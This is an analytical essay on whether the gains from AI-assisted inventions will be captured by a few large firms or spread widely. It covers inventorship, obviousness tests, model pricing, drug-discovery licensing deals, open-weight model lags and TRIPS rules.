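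Disclosing the use of AI does not always lead to a rejection over inventorship. In November 2024 Perritt applied for an American patent on an AI system for detecting infringing products, and disclosed how he had used ChatGPT to develop it. According to Shchetynin and colleagues, the final rejection in March 2025 relied on obviousness and on the rule against patenting abstract ideas, and did not mention inventorship. However, this is only one application, and Perritt had taken care to describe his own contribution.

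In the United States, the main risk of not disclosing AI's role comes later, if the patent is challenged in court. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and patentability* explains that wrong inventorship remains a ground for such a challenge. Crowell's *Who Invented That?* advises companies accused of infringement to raise it and to demand evidence of how the patent owner used AI. Thomson Reuters warns that an owner who knew an AI had conceived the invention but named humans anyway could be accused of inequitable conduct, a form of deceit that can make the whole patent unenforceable.

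A lawsuit could expose a good deal about whether a person or an AI conceived an invention. The most useful evidence would be the order of events. If the claimed structure appears in a model's log on Monday and in a chemist's notebook on Wednesday, the chemist will find it hard to claim the idea. Prompts would show whether the chemist had asked for a general result or a particular solution, and laboratory orders would show whether anyone changed the design before testing it. The named inventors would also have to answer questions under oath. The model's developer may hold some of the records, which would prevent the patent owner from quietly deleting them.

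Few patents end up in court. Suppose that 2 percent do, and that the missing inventor would come to light in half of those cases. An owner who stayed silent would then lose the patent 1 percent of the time, whereas one who gave an honest account of the third enzyme case would lose it nearly every time. Rivals are almost certain to challenge the patents on a best-selling drug, so with the same chance of discovery, the risk of staying silent would be about 50 percent. The rule may therefore restrain drug companies while hardly affecting anyone else. The challenger must also prove that the named inventors are wrong, which is difficult if the company kept few records. Companies have good reason to keep their logs only if the logs show a chemist in charge.

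Shchetynin and colleagues propose that companies, universities or others file a series of test applications in several countries, with the human contribution varying from almost nothing to almost everything. The applicants would describe openly who did what and appeal against any refusals. This would produce rulings sooner than waiting for lawsuits, provided that someone is willing to pay for the applications. No court appears to have invalidated a patent yet on the ground that an AI conceived the invention. The first court to face the question will probably have to decide a case in which a human chose from a model's suggestions, since both sides would have plausible arguments.

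## The case that a few firms will capture the gains

Most of the profit from a patented invention can go to companies other than the inventor. This happened to the British firm EMI with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. The machine was sophisticated, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was slow to provide. General Electric and a company called Technicare could already provide both, and they copied the scanner's main features. Losses on the scanner forced EMI into a takeover in 1979, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Courts upheld some of its patent claims and EMI kept receiving royalties, but competitors made most of the money.

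### Who profits when an idea is easy to copy

David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, uses EMI's hospital scanner to explain who profits from new technology. Teece argues that when an idea is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get. Some complementary assets are generic, such as the ordinary equipment for making running shoes, and an inventor can hire them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, such as a service network for hospital scanners, and take years to build. If a few companies controlled all the specialised assets and the idea had no protection, those companies could take the entire profit. A strong patent prevents this by giving the inventor time to build the assets or a right to license the idea. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, Ceccagnoli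 and Rothaermel's review of the later evidence, also treats the combination of legal protection and specialised assets as critical.

Teece thought strong protection was the exception, and AI may make it even rarer. Competitors could already invent around many patents at modest cost. In the earlier example, 1,000 molecules would block the same enzyme. A patent on one leaves the other 999 open to rivals, and a rival with a good model might find another in a few tests. Unless the patent covers the whole family, its owner needs something else that the rival lacks, such as completed clinical trials.

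Trials are also likely to be scarce. Tomašev and colleagues expect that as ideas become nearly free, discovery will depend on who has the money and facilities to test them. They note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computer-aided design. Trials also need volunteers, whose number is limited.

In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the economist Cecilia Rikap takes the argument further, describing large technology and drug companies as intellectual monopolies. They draw on research by many universities and smaller firms, keep much of the resulting knowledge and data for themselves, and use it to steer the next round of research. On this account, a large company influences what smaller ones work on as well as copying what they invent, and its advantage can outlast any single patent.

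Eli Lilly's TuneLab has some of these features. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) gives it as an example of companies supplying private data to train a shared model in return for access to it. Lilly also trains the models on its own historical data. A small company may get a better model this way than it could build itself, so it is hard to call the exchange unfair. But if the shared model becomes the best in the field, small companies will depend on a platform run by a much larger competitor.

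The economics of AI models also favour large firms. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and that it often improves with more data and use. This makes concentration likely among the companies that build models, but it is weaker evidence of concentration among the companies that use them.

The best evidence linking firms' use of AI to both patents and market concentration is *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Tania Babina and colleagues. They measured American firms' investment in AI by how many AI-skilled workers each firm employed. Firms that invested more grew faster and obtained more product patents. The growth was mostly among larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. However, the data predate ChatGPT. A firm that wanted AI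 then usually had to hire specialists, which is easier for a large company. Now a small firm can subscribe to a model by the month.

### What a model owner can charge

Suppose a chemist could make an invention worth $100 million with the best model and one worth $80 million with the next best, which is free. The owner of the best model can charge at most $20 million, because at any higher price the chemist would do better with the other one. If the next best model led only to an invention worth $20 million, the limit would be $80 million. When the next best model also has a price, the rule is

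highest price = V₁ − V₂ + p₂,

where V₁ is the value of the invention made with the best model, V₂ is the value reachable with the next best, and p₂ is the price of the next best. If the second model in the first example cost $5 million, the best could cost $25 million.

A model can therefore be extremely useful and still earn its owner little if another is nearly as good. Competition between developers, or a good open-weight model, tends to push p₂ down towards the cost of running the model. The model then becomes what Teece calls a generic asset.

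Patents can raise the limit on what the owner of the best model can charge, because only one applicant gets the patent. Suppose two drug companies are racing to patent the same invention, worth $100 million, and the company with the better model always wins. If both use the best model, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 million on average. A company that switched to the second-best model would get nothing. Each would therefore pay almost $50 million for the best model, so its owner could collect nearly $100 million, even though the model adds only $20 million to the invention's value.

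That result is extreme because the example assumes the better model always wins. If a company with the second model still had a 40 percent chance of winning an invention worth $80 million, it could expect $32 million, and neither company would pay more than $18 million for the best model. The model's owner would collect $36 million in total. Companies can also avoid the race by looking for different molecules. But when they can't, a small lead in model quality may be worth far more than the difference in value between what the models produce.

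Access to computing power may matter as much as the quality of the model. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Her figures put the company's annualised revenue at about $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity in 2023, 2024 and 2025. So far, OpenAI's income seems to have followed the amount of computing it could supply more than the value of what customers invented with it.

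### Using the model in-house or selling access

The pricing limit applies only when a developer sells access to others. A developer that uses its best model in-house can keep the whole $100 million if it has everything else the invention needs. Google, for example, can use a better algorithm or chip design from AlphaEvolve in its own data centres. Profiting from a drug is much harder, because the developer would have to run trials or find a partner. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate development, and would combine it with Rosalind, its AI models and tools for the life sciences. The purchase brings OpenAI closer to the later stages of drug development, but software for coordinating trials does not give it the means to run them.

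Most customers currently buy access and keep what they make. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, the customer "owns all Output", and OpenAI transfers any rights it might have. The same clause appears in an August 2026 copy at ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add no general claim to customers' discoveries. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, also give customers their outputs, as do its terms for schools.

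These clauses give an inventor less than they seem to. OpenAI can transfer only the rights it has, and if no human conceived a molecule, there may be no patent rights to transfer. OpenAI also warns in its agreement that outputs may not be unique, so a competitor who asks a similar question may receive the same molecule and own that copy of the output too.

The agreement also bars customers, with some exceptions, from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's. This restriction could affect prices more than the ownership clause does, because the most a developer can charge depends on how good the next best model is. A developer therefore benefits from making rival models harder to build.

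### Taking a share of customers' discoveries

In January 2026, Friar wrote that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created". On a panel in Davos, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, The Information reported.

Some users took this to mean that OpenAI would claim their inventions. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reported a reply from the OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil, who said that any such arrangement would be a special agreement with a large organisation and would not affect individual users. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reported a similar idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 February. He said that OpenAI might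 pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" on the discoveries, but that it had no such partnerships at the time.

OpenAI has since agreed to work with the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* linked that partnership to Friar's licensing idea, but neither company responded to its request for comment. It is too early to conclude that OpenAI has a share in any Novo Nordisk drug.

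Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, doubts that biotech companies would accept such an offer. The pricing limit is one reason a large drug company might refuse: it can pay for computing itself, and will give up a royalty only if that costs less than using another model. A start-up with little money has more reason to agree. Suppose it needs $2 million of computing and has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug worth $1 billion. A 10 percent share of that value would cost it $5 million on average, but it would owe nothing if the project failed. OpenAI would in effect be an investor, and could profit by backing many such projects even if most fail.

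Specialised drug-design companies already have contracts of this kind. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs (2024), a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a partnership with Eli Lilly. Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, and royalties of up to "low double digits" on net sales. This deal and a similar one with Novartis together provided for $83 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion in milestone payments, according to Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis*. In October 2026, another design company, Generate Biomedicines, agreed to similar terms with Zealand Pharma, with $30 million upfront and up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments (The Biotech Times' *Generate Biomedicines and Zealand Pharma ink AI protein deal* (2026)).

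In each of these agreements, the guaranteed payment is only about 2 to 3 percent of the advertised total. The royalty could be more valuable. If a drug sold for $1 billion a year and the royalty were 10 percent, Isomorphic would receive $100 million a year. Lilly would keep $900 million but would have to pay for manufacturing, marketing and the trials. If those cost $600 million a year, Isomorphic would get a quarter of the profit and Lilly the rest.

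That division roughly fits Teece's argument. The design company has something scarce, but the drug company has more of what it takes to sell a drug. Isomorphic's agreement with Johnson & Johnson divides the work in the same way. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), it will make the predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson will run the laboratory tests and continue developing the drugs. Such contracts are poor evidence that AI developers will take nearly all the gains, but better evidence that the gains will go to large companies, since Alphabet backs one side and some of the world's largest drug companies are on the other.

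### How a stricter obviousness test could help large firms

A stricter test seems likely to spread the gains, since it would leave more inventions free for anyone to use. But firms would respond by keeping more inventions secret. Suppose a manufacturing process would be worth $100 million with a patent and $60 million as a secret. If the firm applies, the office publishes the application and then refuses the patent, the process is worth only $10 million, because rivals can copy it. With a 70 percent chance of getting the patent, applying is worth

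0.7 × $100 million + 0.3 × $10 million = $73 million,

so the firm applies. If a stricter test lowers the chance to 40 percent, applying is worth only $46 million and the firm keeps its secret. The firm switches at a chance of about 56 percent.

When a company keeps a process secret instead of patenting it, the public loses the description a patent would have published, and the secret may last longer than a patent's twenty years. Large companies benefit more from such secrets because they can use them more widely. A process that saves $1 million a year per factory is worth ten times as much to a company with ten factories as to a company with one.

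Secrecy can't protect every invention, because competitors can analyse many products, such as pills. Teece points out that some catalysts are easier to protect than they look, because their most important properties depend on their physical structure, and analysing that structure does not reveal how to produce it. Companies that license a chemical process may therefore have to keep buying the catalyst from the inventor. But AI could weaken such secrets if it helps competitors work out the production method.

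Relying on secrecy creates another problem for a small inventor, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers won't pay for an idea until they know what it is, but once they know, they may not need to pay. A patent lets the inventor explain the idea and still charge for it. A company that makes its money from licensing therefore depends heavily on strong patents. Universal Oil Products, one of Teece's examples, developed refining processes and licensed them to oil companies instead of building its own refineries.

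Suppose a start-up invents a new battery that would earn $10 million if the start-up made it alone, or $100 million if a manufacturer with suitable factories made it. With a patent, the start-up can refuse to license the battery. If the two split the extra $90 million equally, the start-up receives $55 million and the manufacturer $45 million. Without a patent, the manufacturer can copy the battery, and the start-up may end up with less than $10 million. In that case, denying the patent would move more than $45 million from a small company to a large one. If ten manufacturers could make the battery equally well, competition would pass much of the $100 million on to customers, so the effect on concentration depends on how scarce the factories are.

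The start-up may also lose its funding. IFI CLAIMS's *IFI Insights* (2026) argues that patents reduce investors' uncertainty about a technology company. IFI sells patent data, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible because an investor can check a patent more easily than a founder's claim that a secret is valuable. A large company can pay for research from its existing sales, so it has less need to reassure investors.

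This argument implies that a stricter test of obviousness could increase concentration in fields where factories or trials are scarce, and would be more likely to reduce it where anyone can make the product. It does not justify granting patents on obvious inventions to help small companies, because large companies would also get such patents and can afford many more of them.

### Who holds patents on AI

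AI patent applications are spread across many applicants. IFI CLAIMS counted 209,518 worldwide in 2025, and Samsung, the largest applicant, filed about 1 percent of them.

| Company | AI patent applications worldwide, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 1.0% |
| Huawei | 1,822 | 0.9% |
| Google | 1,672 | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0.02% |
| Anthropic | 8 | 0.004% |

IFI found no patents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and none on DeepSeek's technology. Musk prefers trade secrets and open source, and has said patents are "for the weak". OpenAI has promised to use its patents only defensively. It had more than $20 billion in annualised revenue in 2025, so its 35 patent applications don't show how important it is.

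Ownership is somewhat more concentrated in generative AI. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts 37,808 new patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) published in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank holds 2,985 families, more than anyone else. It filed virtually all of them in 2023 and they were published in 2025, so they would make up nearly 8 percent of that year's total. SoftBank was not a leading owner two years earlier, so these rankings can change very quickly.

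TechRound reports that the 100 organisations that Clarivate, a patent data company, names as leading innovators hold 16 percent of the AI inventions it judges to be the strongest. That is a large share for 100 organisations, but others hold the remaining 84 percent.

All of these figures count patents on AI technology, not profits or inventions made with AI. A drug company could use AI for every new molecule and hold no patents on AI technology. The figures also leave out secrets, which may be the more valuable part of a model developer's knowledge. The low shares show that no company is close to owning AI technology through patents, but they provide little evidence about who profits from inventing with it.

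### Whether patenting in bulk is worth the cost

A common objection to the fear that a few firms will capture the gains is that patents cost money and competitors can have weak ones invalidated. Even if a model produces a million designs, nobody can afford to patent them all. At an assumed $10,000 per application, that would cost $10 billion before any fees for keeping the patents in force. Protection abroad costs more. Only about 9 percent of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 covered more than one country, and WIPO treats willingness to pay for wider protection as a sign that the applicant expects the invention to be valuable. The share is also low partly because many of the applications are new and applicants often file abroad later.

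This objection rules out patenting everything, but a company only needs to patent enough to obstruct its competitors. At the same assumed price, SoftBank's 2,985 families would have cost about $30 million, which a large company can easily afford and most start-ups cannot. AI could also lower the cost of drafting applications.

Weak patents can also be effective in groups. Suppose a competitor's product might infringe ten patents, each with only a 20 percent chance of surviving a challenge. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

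1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

If each challenge costs $500,000, the competitor would spend $5 million and probably still need a licence. A small company may prefer to pay the owner $1 million and avoid the dispute. Other companies in the same position may wait for someone else to challenge the patents, since a successful challenge would help all of them.

The results may not be independent, however. If all ten patents cover designs that a common model could have produced, a ruling that the first was obvious would make the other nine much easier to challenge. A stricter obviousness test would then reduce concentration by making groups of weak patents cheaper to invalidate. It would help less against companies whose advantage doesn't come from patents. A competitor that defeats every patent on a drug must still get its own version approved, and may have to run its own trials while the original drug's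 data exclusivity lasts.

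## The case that the gains will spread

Most of the value of past inventions went to customers, largely through lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If AI-assisted inventions follow the same pattern, it matters much less who holds the patents on them.

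### Where the 2 percent comes from

Nordhaus worked from totals for American business outside farming rather than adding up the profits on individual inventions. Higher productivity makes goods cost less to produce, which raises profits if innovators keep the saving and lowers prices if competition passes it on. From past movements in productivity, prices and profits, he estimated that innovators keep only about 7 percent of the saving at first. He judged that this advantage then erodes by about 20 percent a year as others catch up.

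A simplified version of the calculation shows how the two numbers combine. Let a be the share that the innovator keeps at first, λ the yearly rate at which it erodes, and r the rate at which future income is discounted. The saving lasts indefinitely but the innovator's part of it does not, so the innovator's share of the total value is

a × r / (r + λ).

With a at 7 percent, λ at 20 percent and r at about 9 percent, this gives 2.2 percent. AI could change a or λ. The first row below is Nordhaus's average, and the others are hypothetical.

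| Case | Kept at first | Yearly erosion | Kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1948–2001 | 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Rivals use AI to copy faster | 7% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Patents let the owner keep half the saving | 50% | 20% | 16% |
| The same, but rivals rarely catch up | 50% | 5% | 32% |

The average covers everything that raised productivity, including methods nobody could own, such as better ways of running a warehouse. A patented drug surely earns its maker more than 2 percent of its value. The data also end in 2001, before the largest technology companies grew to their present size.

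Even if innovators keep only a small share of the value they create, that share could go to a few companies. If AI-assisted inventions created $1 trillion of value and innovators kept 2.2 percent, a single company could collect the entire $22 billion. Nordhaus's figure is good evidence that buyers usually gain most from innovation, but it doesn't measure how many companies divide the rest.

### The price of access

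How much the owner of the best model can charge depends on the quality and price of the next best model. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80 percent. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reproduces OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have compared unfavorably with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China.

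Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI ability is falling vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for ability, speed and other features, and finds a fall of 71 percent a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices to benchmark scores and found a fall of about 40 percent a year, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 percent.

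After two years, the catalyst search described earlier, which takes $50 million of computing power, would cost about $300,000 at the first rate, $4 million at the second and $18 million at the third. A start-up could afford the first price and perhaps the second. Zhu also could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, and a completed task is closer to what an inventor pays for. Cheaper tokens (the pieces of text by which developers charge) may save nothing if a newer model uses more of them to finish the same job.

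The fall in prices comes almost entirely from new models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, models already on sale keep their prices and lose customers instead. This is a fast version of the erosion in Nordhaus's calculation, and it favours buyers. But the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year, which suggests that many moved up to better models rather than taking the whole gain as a smaller bill. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, similarly argues that many people still pay for the best closed models because those models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

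Some of what developers lose on price may go to the owners of chips. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that token prices had tumbled. A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) noted that the cost of renting GPUs, the chips that run the models, had risen during the year. Token prices can also rise again. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But other companies can also host an open-weight model, which limits how much its developer can charge.

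### Three months behind, in a race to file

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored open and closed models on a common scale and counted how many days later the open models matched the closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

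The gap used to be much wider. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. But the lag has not steadily shrunk since then. By Raschka's count, major open-weight releases have mostly been two to six months behind the leading models at launch. It is disputed how much of their performance comes from training on the leading models' outputs.

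These measures cover general ability, but an inventor needs ability in a particular field. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An inventor who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Mozilla, which promotes open source, reports that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below.

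A lag of a few months hardly matters to a company that wants cheaper software. It can matter a great deal in patent law, because the first to file gets the patent. Suppose two laboratories pursue the same invention. One has the best closed model, and the other must wait L months for an open model that is equally good. Once it has its model, each laboratory takes m months on average and is as likely to finish in one month as in any other. The laboratory that waited then files first with a probability of

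½ × e^(−L/m).

A competitor that starts three months behind still wins 39 percent of the time if the project takes a year on average, but only 2.5 percent of the time if AI shortens the project to one month. A fixed lag therefore matters more as inventing gets faster, which weakens the hope that free models alone will give everyone an equal chance at patents.

The obviousness test makes the lag worse for laboratories that wait. Examiners judge whether an invention is obvious by the tools in ordinary use on the filing date. A company that files within weeks of a new model's release can therefore patent results that every laboratory will be able to produce a year later, and hold the exclusive rights for twenty years.

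But most leading closed models are on sale to anyone who can pay. A small laboratory can usually subscribe on the day of release, so the lag mainly hurts those who can't afford the best model or can't send it their confidential data. Developers with unreleased models have a more serious head start. Raschka measures the lag from public release and notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

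### Inventing around a patent

A competitor that loses the race to patent an invention may still be able to enter the market with a design that drops or replaces an element of the patent claim. A language model can break the claim into its elements and suggest such designs, and a specialised model can predict which ones would work.

How well this works depends on how much of the field the patent covers. In the enzyme example, 1,000 molecules would work, and 20 percent of the model's candidates do. A rival facing no patent needs 11 tests for a 90 percent chance of a hit. If a patent covers 600 of the 1,000 and the model cannot be directed away from them, only 8 percent of its candidates both work and fall outside the patent, so the rival needs 28 tests. That is still affordable. The number rises to 230 only when the patent covers 950 of the molecules.

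American courts have made such broad patents harder to keep. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to every antibody that binds a certain protein and blocks its action. Amgen had described 26 of these antibodies and left readers to find the others by trial and error. Better models may eventually make such claims easier to support by making the other antibodies easier to find.

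Quinn (2026), in *AI and Drug Patents*, discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and then pursue related drug candidates and patents of their own. Under a stricter obviousness test, a follower couldn't patent a nearby variant that any chemist with a model would produce, because the original patent application becomes prior art once it is public. The follower could still sell the variant if it falls outside the original claims, but so could everyone else. For a product that needs little testing, this is about the best outcome for buyers, although some firms will respond by keeping inventions secret. For a drug, nobody may be willing to pay for trials of a variant that anyone can sell.

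### New companies

If AI makes inventing cheaper, new companies should appear, and in drug discovery they have. A study in *Science* covered the compound patents of more than 100 AI drug companies, according to IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a patent-law blog post that disputes the study. Some of these companies may exaggerate their use of AI, but 100 is a lot for a field that needs expensive laboratories.

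By February 2025, Insilico Medicine, the developer of rentosertib, had permission to begin human trials of ten molecules, according to IPKat's *Insilico Medicine* (2025). It holds patents on both its AI platform and the chemical structures of its drug candidates, so it can license a drug without giving up the tools used to find it.

These companies' contracts with their partners are less encouraging, because they guarantee only a small part of the advertised payments. Starting a company that designs drugs has become easier, but there is much less evidence that such companies can also test and sell the drugs on their own.

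A broader measure would be the share of patent applications that comes from small companies and individuals. The USPTO already collects most of the data because it charges these applicants reduced fees. But universities and other non-profit organisations also pay the lower rate, and a start-up can lose it by licensing its invention to a large company, so some start-ups' success would show up in a raw count as a decline in small inventors. A rise in small applicants' share since 2023 would support the case for dispersal only if their patents also led to products or licence income, because AI lowers the cost of drafting applications even for worthless inventions.

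### Two readings of Anthropic's accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) took these figures from a securities filing, in which the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

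The loss supports the case that the gains will spread. One of the world's most successful AI developers could not cover its costs in a quarter when demand for its models was very high. Customers paid less for the models than the company spent to develop and supply them, and some of the money went to the owners of data centres. If that continues, developers will not keep much of the profit from their customers' inventions.

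But investors are betting that Anthropic's future yearly profit will roughly match its current yearly revenue. The company went public on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). To justify that price at 25 times yearly profit, it would have to make a profit of $70 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was $68 billion.

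They may be wrong, and a young company often loses money while it builds a position that later becomes very profitable, so the loss is weak evidence either way. Most of the revenue also comes from uses unrelated to patents, such as coding and office work. Even if Anthropic became hugely profitable, that would not show that it was taking the gains from invention.

### Expensive tests and quick followers

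Buyers benefit from cheap imitation only if somebody still funds the original invention. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps deliver new medicines. Competitors can learn what an inventor has found from a published patent application, often years before the drug earns anything. If a model can turn that description into a rival molecule within days, disclosure harms the inventor more than it used to.

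The drug in the earlier example costs $5 million to find and $200 million to test, and brings in $20 million a year. If its maker has the market to itself, it recovers the money in just over ten years. If a follower arrives after two years of sales and takes half the market, recovering the money takes 18 and a half years, which is probably longer than the patent will last, so a company that expects this won't develop the drug.

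But the follower has to run trials too. With half the market, it would earn $10 million a year and need more than twenty years to recover the same $205 million, so it would stay out. AI makes the follower's molecule cheaper, but most of the cost is in the trials.

Cheaper trials would change this. Trials in China cost 50 to 60 percent less than in the United States, according to a GlobalData analysis cited by the trade publication Fierce Biotech. At 60 percent less, the follower would spend $85 million and recover it in eight and a half years. The follower might save even more, because the original company's results would already show that blocking this enzyme helps patients. The objection is therefore strongest where a follower can test cheaply or learn from someone else's trials.

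The same article gives an example of a follower getting ahead, though it doesn't involve AI. In 2019 the Stanford researcher Irving Weissman published a paper in *Nature* on CD24, a promising target for cancer drugs. Pheast Therapeutics, a company founded on that work, began its first human trial in April 2025. Antengene, based in Shanghai, had been testing its own CD24 drug in trials since 2023. The early disclosure was a scientific paper, so a change to patent law would not have prevented this.

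Lawyers quoted by Fierce Biotech advise small companies to stay quiet for longer, claim as broadly as possible and patent neighbouring ideas. One sometimes suggests filing a cheap application on a project the company is about to abandon, to mislead anyone watching. These tactics protect the inventor but harm the public, because they delay disclosure or add misleading applications to the patent record. Longer data exclusivity would not stop a competitor that runs its own trials, so a drug that is costly to test and easy to imitate may need a reasonably broad patent.

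The gains can be shared through taxes or public ownership as well as through competition. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models when a government that collects part of the income from AI in these ways could pay for a broad transfer worth 11 percent of GDP. At today's collection rate of roughly 15 percent, AI would have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI. If the government collected a third, 3.2 times would be enough. In this model, opening a concentrated market to competition can reduce the profits available to tax. Buyers gain from the lower prices, but people who don't buy the products may get less.

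### Measurements that would separate the two forecasts

| Measurement | If a few firms capture the gains | If the gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of products invented with AI | Stay high as the cost of inventing falls | Fall with the cost |
| Time until a rival sells a working alternative | Stays the same or lengthens | Shortens |
| Price gap between the best model and the next best, per completed inventive task | Persists | Shrinks |
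| Small companies' share of patents and of licence income | Falls | Rises |
| Model developers' profit margins once their growth slows | High | Ordinary |

Prices are the most informative of these because they show directly what buyers gain. Studying them also comes closest to Nordhaus's method, which economists could apply to one industry at a time instead of the whole economy. The method works best for products such as pumps and batteries, where a new model replaces an old one. A first treatment for a disease has no earlier price to compare with, so researchers would have to estimate what it is worth to patients.

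The time until a rival appears is easier to measure, and it can change within a few years. For each new drug target, researchers could count the months between the first human trial of a medicine aimed at it and the first human trial of a competitor's medicine for the same target. They would have to compare targets with similar trial costs, or they might credit AI with a change that came from cheaper trials.

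The margins alone can be misleading. If model developers earn ordinary profits while drug companies and chip owners earn much more, competition among developers has moved the rents to other large companies, and buyers may have gained very little.

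## Which countries gain from patents on AI-assisted inventions

The people who profit from a patent and the buyers who pay higher prices because of it often live in different countries. Suppose an engineer at a Korean company designs a better battery with the help of an AI model. If the company patents the battery in Kenya, Kenyan buyers pay more for it and the company's shareholders collect the difference. If it patents the battery only in Korea and the United States, anyone may make and sell it in Kenya, because patents are national. Each country therefore decides, within limits, which foreign inventors its buyers must pay.

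### What TRIPS leaves open

The limits come mainly from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property. Its central rule, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 27*, requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology for inventions that are new, useful in industry and "involve an inventive step". A footnote to the rule, reproduced in a commentary hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lets members treat "inventive step" as a synonym for "non-obvious", but the agreement defines neither term. IISD's *Sustainability Toolkit for Trade Negotiators* concludes that countries can make the scope of patents broad or narrow. A country could probably comply with TRIPS whether it assumed that its skilled person had the best AI model on the market, an ordinary one or none.

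Article 27 forbids discrimination by place of invention or field of technology, so a higher bar for drugs alone, or for inventions made abroad, would be hard to defend. The case against a special bar for AI-assisted inventions is less clear, because using AI is a way of inventing rather than a field of technology. A country can avoid the question by assuming that the skilled person has whatever tools are ordinary in each field. The same rule then applies to everyone, although it will lead to more refusals in the fields that use AI most.

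A country must also decide whether to judge obviousness by the tools researchers ordinarily use at home or worldwide. If few laboratories in Kenya use AI, a Kenyan examiner who judged by local practice would assume that a skilled person works without it. Foreign companies could then get Kenyan patents on inventions that examiners elsewhere would refuse as obvious. A country that imports most of its technology should therefore use the worldwide standard, even if its own researchers are behind.

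TRIPS sets only minimum standards, and many countries have promised more in bilateral treaties. Morocco's 2004 trade agreement with the United States requires patents on new uses of known products, which TRIPS does not mention. A strict standard can also provoke a legal claim. Canadian courts used to cancel drug patents if the drug did not do what the application had promised. Eli Lilly lost two patents this way and sought about C$500 million from Canada under the investment rules of the North American trade agreement. A tribunal rejected the claim in 2017. That dispute was about usefulness, but a country that made its inventive step standard stricter could face similar pressure, and a poorer country might back down before any tribunal ruled.

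### The trade-off for a country that imports technology

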